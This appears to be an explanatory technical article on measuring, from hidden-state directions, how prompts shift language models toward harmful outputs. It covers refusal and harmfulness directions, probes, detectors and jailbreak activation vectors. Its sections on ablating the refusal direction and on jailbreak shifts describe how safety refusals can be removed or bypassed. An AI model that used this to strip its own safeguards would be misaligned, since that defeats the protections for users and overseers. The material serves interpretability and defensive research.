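# Measuring how prompts shift language models toward harmful outputs before generation

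## What happens inside a model before it writes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It turns a prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states, then uses them to give every possible next piece of text a probability. Some prompts make a harmful continuation, such as abuse or instructions for a crime, much more probable than others. Because the hidden states exist before the model writes anything, researchers can measure how far a prompt has moved them and try to predict whether a harmful response will follow.

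### Where the question came from

The first measurements used only text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 sentences of English web text in half and gave the first halves to five language models as prompts. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt, then scored prompts and continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

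Two 2021 reports measured continuations across the full range of prompt toxicity. *Scaling Language Models*, which introduced DeepMind's Gopher models, found that continuations became more toxic as prompts did, with a steeper increase in larger models, but were on average less toxic than the prompts. *GLaM*, on a Google model, also compared the model's continuations with the original human ones. The model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompt, while the human ones became slightly less toxic as the prompt became more toxic. The finding about the model does not depend on the human results, which are a poor guide to how people write in general. Gehman and colleagues had chosen the sentences to fill four bands of toxicity, and the toxic part was usually in only one half of the sentence.

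The Gopher report also describes an early case of a prompt shifting a model toward safer outputs. The researchers did no retraining, but when they put a description of a respectful, polite assistant before the conversation, toxicity no longer rose with model size.

### One prompt, step by step

A language model turns input text into output text through a fixed sequence of calculations. An example is Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model with public weights, responding to "What is the capital of France?", the example question in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation.

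A chat model receives the user's question as part of a longer string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so software has to turn the conversation into one string with special markers, following rules called the chat template. For Llama 3.1, the string opens with a start marker and a header for the system role, followed by two lines of dates and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". A header for the user and the question come next, and a marker ends each of these two turns. The string finishes with a header for the assistant with nothing after it. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

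A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or markers, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers that is the starting value of the hidden state at that position.

From there the vector passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which works only on the position itself. Both steps add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in a form equivalent to

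$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the feed-forward step adds. The running sum is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a channel that all layers share, so that a late layer can use what an early one wrote. That sharing is also the reason it makes sense to look for a direction in the stream that keeps its meaning across layers, though whether a given direction does so is something to test.

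At each position, attention uses information only from that position and earlier ones. The state at "France" therefore contains nothing about the question mark after it, and only the state at the last token of the formatted prompt can include information from the whole prompt. In Llama 3.1, that token is part of the assistant header or the line break after it, depending on the software, rather than a word of the question. Hugging Face's guide lists Llama among the models with no special tokens before the response, which does not match Meta's page for Llama 3.1. Printing the formatted prompt before taking measurements shows which token is last.

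The model processes all prompt positions in a single pass, the prefill. At the end of it, the final state at the last prompt token gives the probabilities of the first response token:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and LN is a normalization that rescales the vector. The matrix $W_U$ turns the vector's 4,096 numbers into 128,000 scores called logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the final values add up to 1.

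An example with invented numbers shows how a change in the model's final state changes the probabilities of its next token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and a harmful request gives "I" (the usual start of a refusal) a logit of 4, "Sure" a logit of 2 and "Here" a logit of 1. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which normalize to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If rewording the request changes the final state so that the logits become 2, 3 and 1, the probabilities become 24%, 67% and 9%.

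Counting one hidden state per layer, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers to examine for the last prompt token alone, and about 5.2 million for a 40-token prompt. What each number means depends on the model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as having hidden states of the same length in 36 layers, but there is no reason to expect the hundredth number to mean the same thing in both models.

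### One distribution, many responses

To produce a response, the software draws one token from the first distribution, appends it, runs the layers for the new position, and draws again until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

With fixed weights and sampling settings, the prompt completely determines this distribution, but not which response is sampled from it. One of the settings is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the toy case, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "I" from 84% to 98%. By convention, temperature 0 means always choosing the most probable token.

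*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary when a model answers the same request repeatedly. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation comes from changing the temperature, which changes the output distribution itself. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Even at temperature 0, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests received more than one label, which Larsen attributes to small differences in GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent labeling.

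So the quantity worth predicting is a probability, the total weight that the distribution puts on harmful responses:

$$r(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, H(x)} P(y \mid x),$$

with $H(x)$ standing for the set of harmful responses to $x$. A single test response is one draw, and a poor estimate of a small $r$. If $r(x)$ is 5%, one draw will usually look safe, yet the chance of at least one harmful response in 25 independent draws is $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%. Gehman and colleagues' result for GPT-3 looks different in this light. If every non-toxic prompt had carried the same risk, a 50% chance of something toxic in 25 continuations would correspond to only 2.7% per continuation. (Prompts vary, so the true average was higher.)

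Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens of its response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of the responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared safety-trained models with their base models on harmful answers, and found that the next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. This is a good reason to study the last prompt token, whose final state sets the odds of those opening words. The reason is probably weaker for current models that write out their reasoning before answering, because their first token begins the reasoning and may not show whether the model will refuse.

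### The harmful output region

The set $H(x)$ needs a judge: a person with guidelines, a classifier such as Perspective API, or a language model with a written rubric. The harmful output region is the set of responses that the chosen judge labels harmful. By extension, the term also covers the hidden states from which such responses are likely,

$$R_\tau = \{\,h : P(\text{harmful response} \mid h) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

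With $\tau = 0.5$, the region contains the states from which a harmful response is at least as likely as a harmless one. The region is much larger with $\tau = 0.01$.

The state at the last prompt token determines the probabilities of only the first response token, which complicates this extension. When the model writes later tokens, it also attends to the other prompt positions, so two prompts could share a state at one position and layer and still differ in risk. The probability in the formula is therefore an average over a population of prompts that lead to similar states, and it can change if that population changes.

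Researchers also have no agreed boundary for the region of harmful outputs. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) describes a hypothetical oracle that would give the probability that any text could cause real-world harm, but because nobody has one, it uses a trained classifier instead. Every study of harmful output relies on some substitute of this kind, and the substitutes don't always agree. Larsen's two judges, given the same rubric, agreed on 89.1% of labels, but most responses were refusals, so two judges labeling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 71%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62. For Llama 3.1 8B, switching judges changed the share of requests with unstable labels from 32% to 27.3%.

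The boundary is much more blurred for some subjects than for others. For each request, Larsen calculated the share of its 20 responses that had the most common label. This share averaged 0.990 for requests about self-harm and 0.568 for requests for copyrighted text. The models complied fully in 45.9% of the copyright cases. Reciting a song lyric may not belong in the same region as giving instructions for a weapon, and a benchmark that mixes them will blur the boundary however accurately researchers measure hidden states.

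The harmfulness of a response is also separate from the harmfulness of the request. A model that declines to write malware gives a harmless response to a harmful request. Gehman and colleagues found the opposite case, in which models continued non-toxic prompts with toxic text.

### Prompt-induced shift

A hidden state on its own says little, because there is no natural zero to measure it from. The prompt-induced shift is the difference between the state a prompt produces and the state a stated comparison prompt produces, at the same layer and usually at the last prompt token:

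$$\Delta_\ell(x, x_0) = h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x_0).$$

The comparison prompt $x_0$ might be the same request without an added instruction, or the same request in plainer words. The measured shift depends on that choice, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the comparison prompt. Both prompts should end in the same template tokens, because otherwise part of the difference will reflect the formatting.

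The length of a shift does not determine whether it matters for harm. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, with $h(x_0) = (1, 2)$ and $h(x) = (4, 6)$. The shift $\Delta$ is $(3, 4)$, with length 5. Its projection on a direction $u$, a vector of length 1, is the dot product $u \cdot \Delta$. For $u = (1, 0)$ the projection is 3. For $u = (0.8, -0.6)$ it is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so a property that varies along this direction would not change even though the shift is large. Most of the practical work is finding directions that track harmfulness and refusal.

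Hidden states differ from text embeddings, though both are vectors that can represent a passage. A text embedding usually comes from a separate language model that turns sentences into vectors. It is also different from the token embeddings inside the chat model. The safety classifier in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time* uses text embeddings. A prompt's text embedding depends only on its words and the embedding model, so it stays the same even if one chat model refuses the prompt and another complies, while the hidden states of the two chat models can differ. However, computing a text embedding doesn't require access to the chat model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems.

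### Refusals, jailbreaks and detector scores

A refusal is a response in which the model declines the request in the prompt. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a refusal into a refusal statement and a rationale that explains it. It finds that the stock statements in safety-training data contribute significantly to false refusals, in which a model refuses a harmless query. A model that refuses 12 of 400 harmless questions has a false-refusal rate of 3%.

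A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. If a model refuses 196 of 200 harmful requests in plain form but only 140 after someone rewrites them, the rewriting has jailbroken the model on at least 56 requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given jailbreak, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The same share without an attack, which Qi and colleagues call the harmfulness rate, is 2% here. An attack success rate means little without both that baseline and the number of tries the attacker had at each request.

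The remaining measures describe a detector that flags prompts it predicts will lead to a harmful response. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts lead to a harmful response, and the detector flags 80 of those and 45 of the other 900.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the detector flags | 45 / 900 = 5% |
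| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one | Harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; 5 of 6 pairs are in the right order, so 0.83 |

F1 depends heavily on how common harmful cases are in the test set. A test set in which one prompt in 1,000 leads to harm is closer to ordinary traffic than one with a rate of one in ten. At the lower rate, 100 of 100,000 prompts lead to harm. The same detector, still with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, correctly flags 80 of them but also raises 4,995 false alarms. Its precision falls to 1.6% and its F1 to 0.03.

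AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positive cases and needs no threshold. Guessing gives 0.5. The largest Gopher model reached about 0.76 at labeling comments as toxic when given 20 examples, and Gehman and colleagues cite 0.97 for Perspective API on its own kind of data. A detector with a high AUROC can still be weak in practice, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many with far more false alarms than an operator would accept.

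## Building a scale for harm and refusal

Projecting a hidden state onto a direction turns it into a single number. To find that direction, researchers record hidden states for two sets of prompts that differ in the property they care about, then compute the line through the two sets' averages. A new prompt's hidden state projects to a point on this line, either between the averages or beyond them.

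### From two sets of prompts to one number

A harmfulness direction starts from a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and a refusal direction starts from requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The labels can come from people or from the model's own behavior. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) built its refusal direction from a single safety dataset, split by whether the model refused each prompt. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) likewise grouped its prompts by the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct, because it was studying what the model represents. The two ways of labeling disagree on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, and these cases are very informative.

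The researcher next chooses a comparison prompt, which for a reworded harmful request is normally the plain version. The researcher then runs the prefill on every prompt and saves the hidden states at each layer for the last few positions. If the labels are based on refusals, the researcher also has to generate responses.

Choosing a layer and position is mostly a matter of testing them on prompts set aside for that purpose. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B but the fifth token from the end for Llama 3.1 8B, which is probably the marker that closes the user's turn. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, narrowed the choice by running a model on two prompts that differed only in a city name,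 which made one statement true and the other false. They then copied hidden states from one run into the other, one position and layer at a time. Copying the states around the statement's final punctuation changed the model's true-or-false answer, so they took their measurements there. Whichever method is used, the final accuracy figure should come from a third group of prompts, because 32 layers and five positions give 160 candidates, and the best one will look good partly by luck.

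The simplest way to compute the direction is the difference of means. With $\mu_+$ for the average state of one set and $\mu_-$ for the average of the other,

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

A new prompt's projection is $s(x) = u \cdot h(x)$. Raw projections are hard to compare between models, so it helps to express them as a fraction of the gap between the two means:

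$$g(x) = \frac{u \cdot (h(x) - \mu_-)}{u \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}.$$

This puts the average harmless request at 0 and the average harmful one at 1.

Suppose again that hidden states had only two numbers. Refused harmful requests have a mean state of (3, 2), and harmless requests have a mean of (1, 0). The difference is (2, 2), with length 2.83, so the unit direction is (0.707, 0.707). The two means project to 3.54 and 0.71. Someone rewords a harmful request, which moves its state from (3, 2) to (1.5, 2). Its projection falls by 1.06 to 2.47. This drop is 37.5% of the gap between the two projected means, so $g$ is now 0.625. A different rewording moves the original state by (2, −2), to (5, 0). This move is almost twice as long (2.83 against 1.5), but the projection stays at 3.54.

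The 37.5% is a distance along the scale, not a change in the probability of a harmful response. Converting the distance into a probability change requires a separate step with its own data.

### A large shift can have little effect

The move of (2, −2) is invented, but real models behave similarly. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far example tests in a programming prompt moved the model's state at the prompt's last token, and how often the resulting program was correct. Distance was measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two states (cosine distance), averaged over tasks and layers. On 378 short tasks, adding one, two or three tests moved the state by 0.0234, 0.0262 and 0.0289, with pass rates of 65.9%, 68.3% and 68.3%. Prompts that kept the three tests but dropped the task description moved the state furthest, by 0.0428,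 and correctness fell.

The same pattern appeared with a larger model on 175 harder problems. With no tests, the model solved 69 problems. Relevant tests moved its state by 0.0185, and it solved 74. Tests copied from another problem moved its state about twice as far, by 0.0386, with no visible benefit, and it solved 68. These figures come from early runs, and the difference between 68 and 74 could be noise, since two runs with identical plain prompts solved 69 and 73.

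### Other ways to compute the direction

The difference of means ignores how widely the states in each set are spread. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states after subtracting each set's own mean. Say that in the two-number example the first number has a variance of 4 within each set, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Then $w = (0.5, 2)$. On this scale the gap between the means is 5 and the reworded request at (1.5, 2) has lost 0.75, which is 15% of the gap instead of 37.5%. LDA discounts the movement because the first number varies a lot among ordinary prompts anyway. So "how far did the prompt move?" has no answer until the estimator is fixed. LDA also needs a great deal of data. With 4,096 numbers per state and a few hundred prompts, $\Sigma$ has no inverse,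 and the usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal.

Logistic regression skips the means and looks for the weights that best predict the labels. It models the probability that a state belongs to the harmful set as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}},$$

and picks $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The direction is $w$ divided by its length. When there are fewer prompts than numbers in a state, some $w$ will nearly always separate the training sets perfectly, even with random labels, so accuracy on the training prompts is worthless. The direction also changes with $\lambda$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) left a logistic probe out of its main tests because it needed a direction that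 did not depend on such settings.

Logistic regression usually classifies at least as well as the difference of means. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, it and another trained linear classifier had the highest accuracy, with the difference of means somewhat behind. But Marks and Tegmark explain why a better classifier can be a worse estimate of the direction the model uses. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. The unrelated feature then adds noise to any projection on the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature, which improves the classification but moves the result off the truth direction. In the difference of means, the unrelated feature averages out if it is equally common in both sets.

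They tested this by adding each direction to the model's hidden states and checking whether the model changed its verdict on statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a difference of means computed from statements about cities scored 0.77, and a logistic direction from the same statements scored 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage of the difference of means may depend on the model.

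*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar distinction. It recommends the difference of means for finding how states change with a concept, as long as other factors are controlled, and notes that training a probe may give a different direction because that direction detects the concept better. The difference of means is therefore the sensible default for measuring a prompt-induced shift, while logistic regression suits a detector that only has to flag prompts. LDA is a good choice when new prompts will resemble those used to estimate the covariance, but risky otherwise.

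### Adding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) used a difference of means to study what makes chat models refuse. In each model they studied, they found a single direction that made the model refuse even harmless instructions when added to its hidden states. Erasing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, with minimal effect on its other abilities.

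Adding means replacing a state $h$ with $h + \alpha u$ for some strength $\alpha$. Erasing, or ablation, means subtracting the state's component along the direction, $h - (u \cdot h)u, $ so that its projection becomes zero. In the toy example, ablation turns (3, 2) into (0.5, −0.5). Addition shows that more of the direction is enough to cause a refusal, and ablation shows that refusal requires it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checked its own direction with both tests before using it to measure anything.

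A direction computed from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers could track either harm or refusal, because the two sets differ in both. Later work often treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that chat models refuse far less often without the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. Those tokens have no content of their own, so something about refusal seemed to form there. The researchers compared two token positions, the last in the instruction and the last in the whole prompt.

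At each position, they computed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then looked at which cluster the mismatched cases fell into, meaning harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

| Request | Model's response | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last prompt token |
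|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The states group by whether the request is harmful at the earlier position, and by whether the model is about to refuse at the later one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers the neighboring positions. The last instruction token was the only position where both mismatched groups (harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused) sorted by harmfulness in every model.

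Zhao and colleagues note that the table could also be explained if the later position represents harmfulness too and the model misjudged the mismatched cases. To rule this out, they used interventions. They computed the harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two was about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by counting refusals.

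They therefore designed a task in which the two directions should produce opposite words. After each request, they appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to bake a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

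The last result is the most informative. If the refusal direction meant "this is harmful", adding it to a harmful request should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, it produced "No", which sounds like a refusal but in this context denies the harm. The harmless case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a push toward "No" would hide any shift in the model's judgment toward "Certainly". The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects, but it leaves open whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or just a preference for words like "No" and "Sorry".

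Zhao and colleagues turned this work into a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster that its hidden state is closer to. Overall, it performed comparably to Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75% and Llama Guard 17.8%. All the prompts in that test were harmful, so these figures are recall, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. However, Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse, so it was not just flagging everything. It kept working after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, because the training changed the refusals much more than the harmfulness representation.

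Latent Guard measures how harmful a request is, so its accuracy does not measure how well it predicts harmful responses. Because harmfulness and refusal can be measured separately, each prompt could be plotted on two axes, one for each. Some jailbreaks lower only the refusal score.

### What an intervention proves

A probe with perfect accuracy shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that later layers use it. Fel and colleagues demonstrated the difference with an image model that sorted photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. In the training photographs the background always matched the bird, and the ordinary model relied on it, scoring 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they retrained the model with a penalty on using the background, several versions of the penalty raised that score above 90%. The retrained models had largely stopped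 using the background, but the original background direction still detected it almost perfectly.

Experiments that add or ablate a direction are stronger evidence than any probe accuracy figure because they change one thing inside the model, keep the prompt fixed and measure the effect on the output. If request length happened to correlate with harmfulness, a probe could succeed by detecting length, but adding a length direction would be unlikely to change the model's answer to "Could this cause harm?"

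Researchers can also swap in real states instead of adding a vector. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, ran pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in only a few keywords, and replaced part of the harmful run with the same part of the harmless one. They scored each part $M$ by how much closer the swap brought the next-token probabilities to those of the harmless run:

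$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\text{swapped}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1.$$

Each norm is the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. If the two runs are 1.2 apart before the swap and 0.5 apart after it, the indirect effect is 0.7.

Their results for whole layers were strongly positive late in the model, near zero in the middle and negative at the last layer. This is hard to reconcile with the method as they describe it. Everything after a given layer depends only on the states at that layer, so replacing all the states at any layer with those from the harmless run should reproduce the harmless output exactly. Prompt pairs with different numbers of tokens might explain the discrepancy. The layer profile needs to be measured again with pairs of equal length before anyone uses it to choose where to measure.

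Even a clean intervention shows only that a direction changes the model's output, not that it represents the concept it is named for. Marks and Tegmark computed one direction from text that was neither true nor false and varied only in whether its last word was probable. As a truth classifier, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet when added to the hidden states of the 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.70 at making false statements pass as true, close to the 0.77 for the direction from statements about cities. The likely reason is that true statements about Spanish words are also the probable ones. Identifying the concept therefore takes further tests, like the question about harm that Zhao and colleagues appended. An added vector may also create a state that no actual prompt could produce.

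### Why one direction may be too few

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied across risk categories, while the refusal direction was more consistent. A harmfulness direction fitted mostly to requests about weapons might therefore give low readings for requests about fraud.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, is too vague, or requires an ability the model lacks. The directions were distinct, though the safety-related ones lay closer to one another than to the rest. Adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. After ablation, however, other components of refusal remained. This is consistent with refusal having a shared core and separate parts for each kind, so experiments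 that only add directions can make refusal look simpler than it is.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging, and found several that work independently of one another. They also showed that two directions can be at right angles without being independent. Because the model's later layers are not linear, changing its internal state along one direction can alter how it uses the other.

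Some information may not lie along any direction. Fel and colleagues used a standard erasure method to remove the linear trace of the background from one layer of their image model. A newly trained linear probe at that layer then fell to an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. A projection of zero therefore does not guarantee that the model has lost the information.

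One response is to fit several directions and report a projection on each. These projections will overlap unless the directions are at right angles. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, as in Llama 2, moving a state by one unit along the refusal direction also changes its harmfulness projection by 0.1. That overlap is acceptable, but at 0.6 the two projections would largely measure the same thing.

### Topic and format in the prompt sets

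A difference of means captures every average difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to harm. Suppose hidden states had a third number that rises by 5 whenever a prompt is phrased as a question, and that 90% of the harmful prompts are questions but only 10% of the harmless ones. The difference of means is then (2, 2, 4), and the unit direction is (0.41, 0.41, 0.82). Rephrasing a harmless statement as a question raises its projection by 4.1, while changing a harmless request into a harmful one of the same form raises it by only 1.6. The direction mainly detects questions, but it would still look like a good harm detector on test prompts drawn from the same two sources.

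Differences in topic cause the same problem. If the harmful set is mostly about chemicals and computer networks and the harmless set is mostly about recipes, the direction will partly separate chemistry from cooking, and a chemistry student's homework will score as harmful.

The usual defense is to match the sets. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent builds such directions automatically, writing 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word expressing the concept. Fel and colleagues matched pictures by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. When the concept is harm, matching by keyword may produce a direction that tracks alarming words rather than harm itself. Some pairs should therefore put the alarming word in the harmless prompt, as in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

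Marks and Tegmark used a version of this idea. In their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text, so a direction found from those statements alone could have tracked either truth or probability. In the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation was −0.63. Probes trained on both sets generalized better, but adding opposite statements did not always make interventions more effective. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85 for cities but cut it from 0.71 to 0.26 for statements comparing two numbers. They had no explanation for the drop.

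When matching isn't possible, regression can separate a known nuisance. *Decodability is Not Causality* follows this approach for truth, and the idea amounts to fitting

$$h_i = c + y_i\,t + z_i\,f + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of interest, $z_i$ is the nuisance (there, whether the statement contains a negation), $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains. The researcher keeps $t$ and discards $f$. This only works for nuisances that someone has thought to label, and it fails if $y$ and $z$ always occur together. Recording $z$ for the question example above would be easy, while "sounds like an internet forum" would be much harder.

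An easy way to test for unlabeled nuisance variables is to build the direction twice from different topics and compare the results. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divided its topics into halves 20 times, fitted a direction to each half and calculated their cosine similarity. In the smaller of two models, using the state at the last token, the similarity for English prompts was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for logistic weights. For Yoruba prompts, it was 0.105 and −0.016. The Yoruba directions were almost at right angles, so a reading on either would depend mostly on which topics were in the set.

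## How reworded harmful requests move the model

A jailbreak changes the wording around a harmful request but not what the request asks for. Running the model on the plain request and on the reworded one therefore gives the shift that the rewording causes. For an attack type $j$ and $n$ requests, the average shift is

$$v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(J_j(x_i)) - h(x_i)\big],$$

where $J_j(x_i)$ is the reworded version of request $x_i$. The subject of the request cancels out if it affects both versions equally. Suppose a request about weapons moves from (6, 2) to (5, 4), and one about fraud moves from (1, 2) to (0, 4). The requests start far apart, but both shifts are (−1, 2).

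Pairing each request with its reworded version isolates the effect of the rewording, but doesn't show which part of the rewording defeats the refusal. A jailbreak may also make the prompt longer, add a list of rules or switch languages, and $v_j$ includes the effects of all these changes. Putting a harmless request in the same wording shows how far the wording moves any prompt. Comparing jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that the model refused also helps.

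### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released in 2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used paired prompts to test whether unrelated attacks move a model in the same way. They collected 26 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests, and kept the types that worked well on each model. For each type, they averaged the activation shift over 282 pairs, measured at the last instruction token in a middle layer. Their main results cover four chat models that are easy to jailbreak.

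Within each model, the vectors for different attacks all had positive cosine similarities with one another, averaging between 0.49 and 0.66. These vectors included one for nonsense suffixes, which an algorithm finds by searching for text that makes the model comply.

Some of this similarity is arithmetic, because every vector starts from the same plain requests. Suppose the plain requests average (1, 0, 0), one attack averages (0, 1, 0) and another averages (0, 0, 1). The two attack averages have a cosine similarity of 0, but the shifts from the plain requests are (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The best check is a vector that Ball and colleagues computed for translating the requests into Italian, which seldom worked as a jailbreak. That vector starts from the same plain requests but was markedly less similar to the others, so the arithmetic is probably not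 the whole explanation.

They also tested the vectors on jailbreaks that had succeeded, subtracting a vector from the hidden states at every token. The vector often came from a different attack type. To find out how much of the effect came from harmfulness, they repeated the test after removing the harmfulness direction from each vector. They derived that direction from harmful requests and harmless versions that ChatGPT had written using mostly the same words. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still worked.

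| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The first column shows that the vectors share a component that can restore refusal. It is weaker evidence that all the attacks work by changing that component. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding a refusal direction, so an edit that pushes toward refusal could stop a jailbreak however the jailbreak works. In Qwen, the edit stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points.

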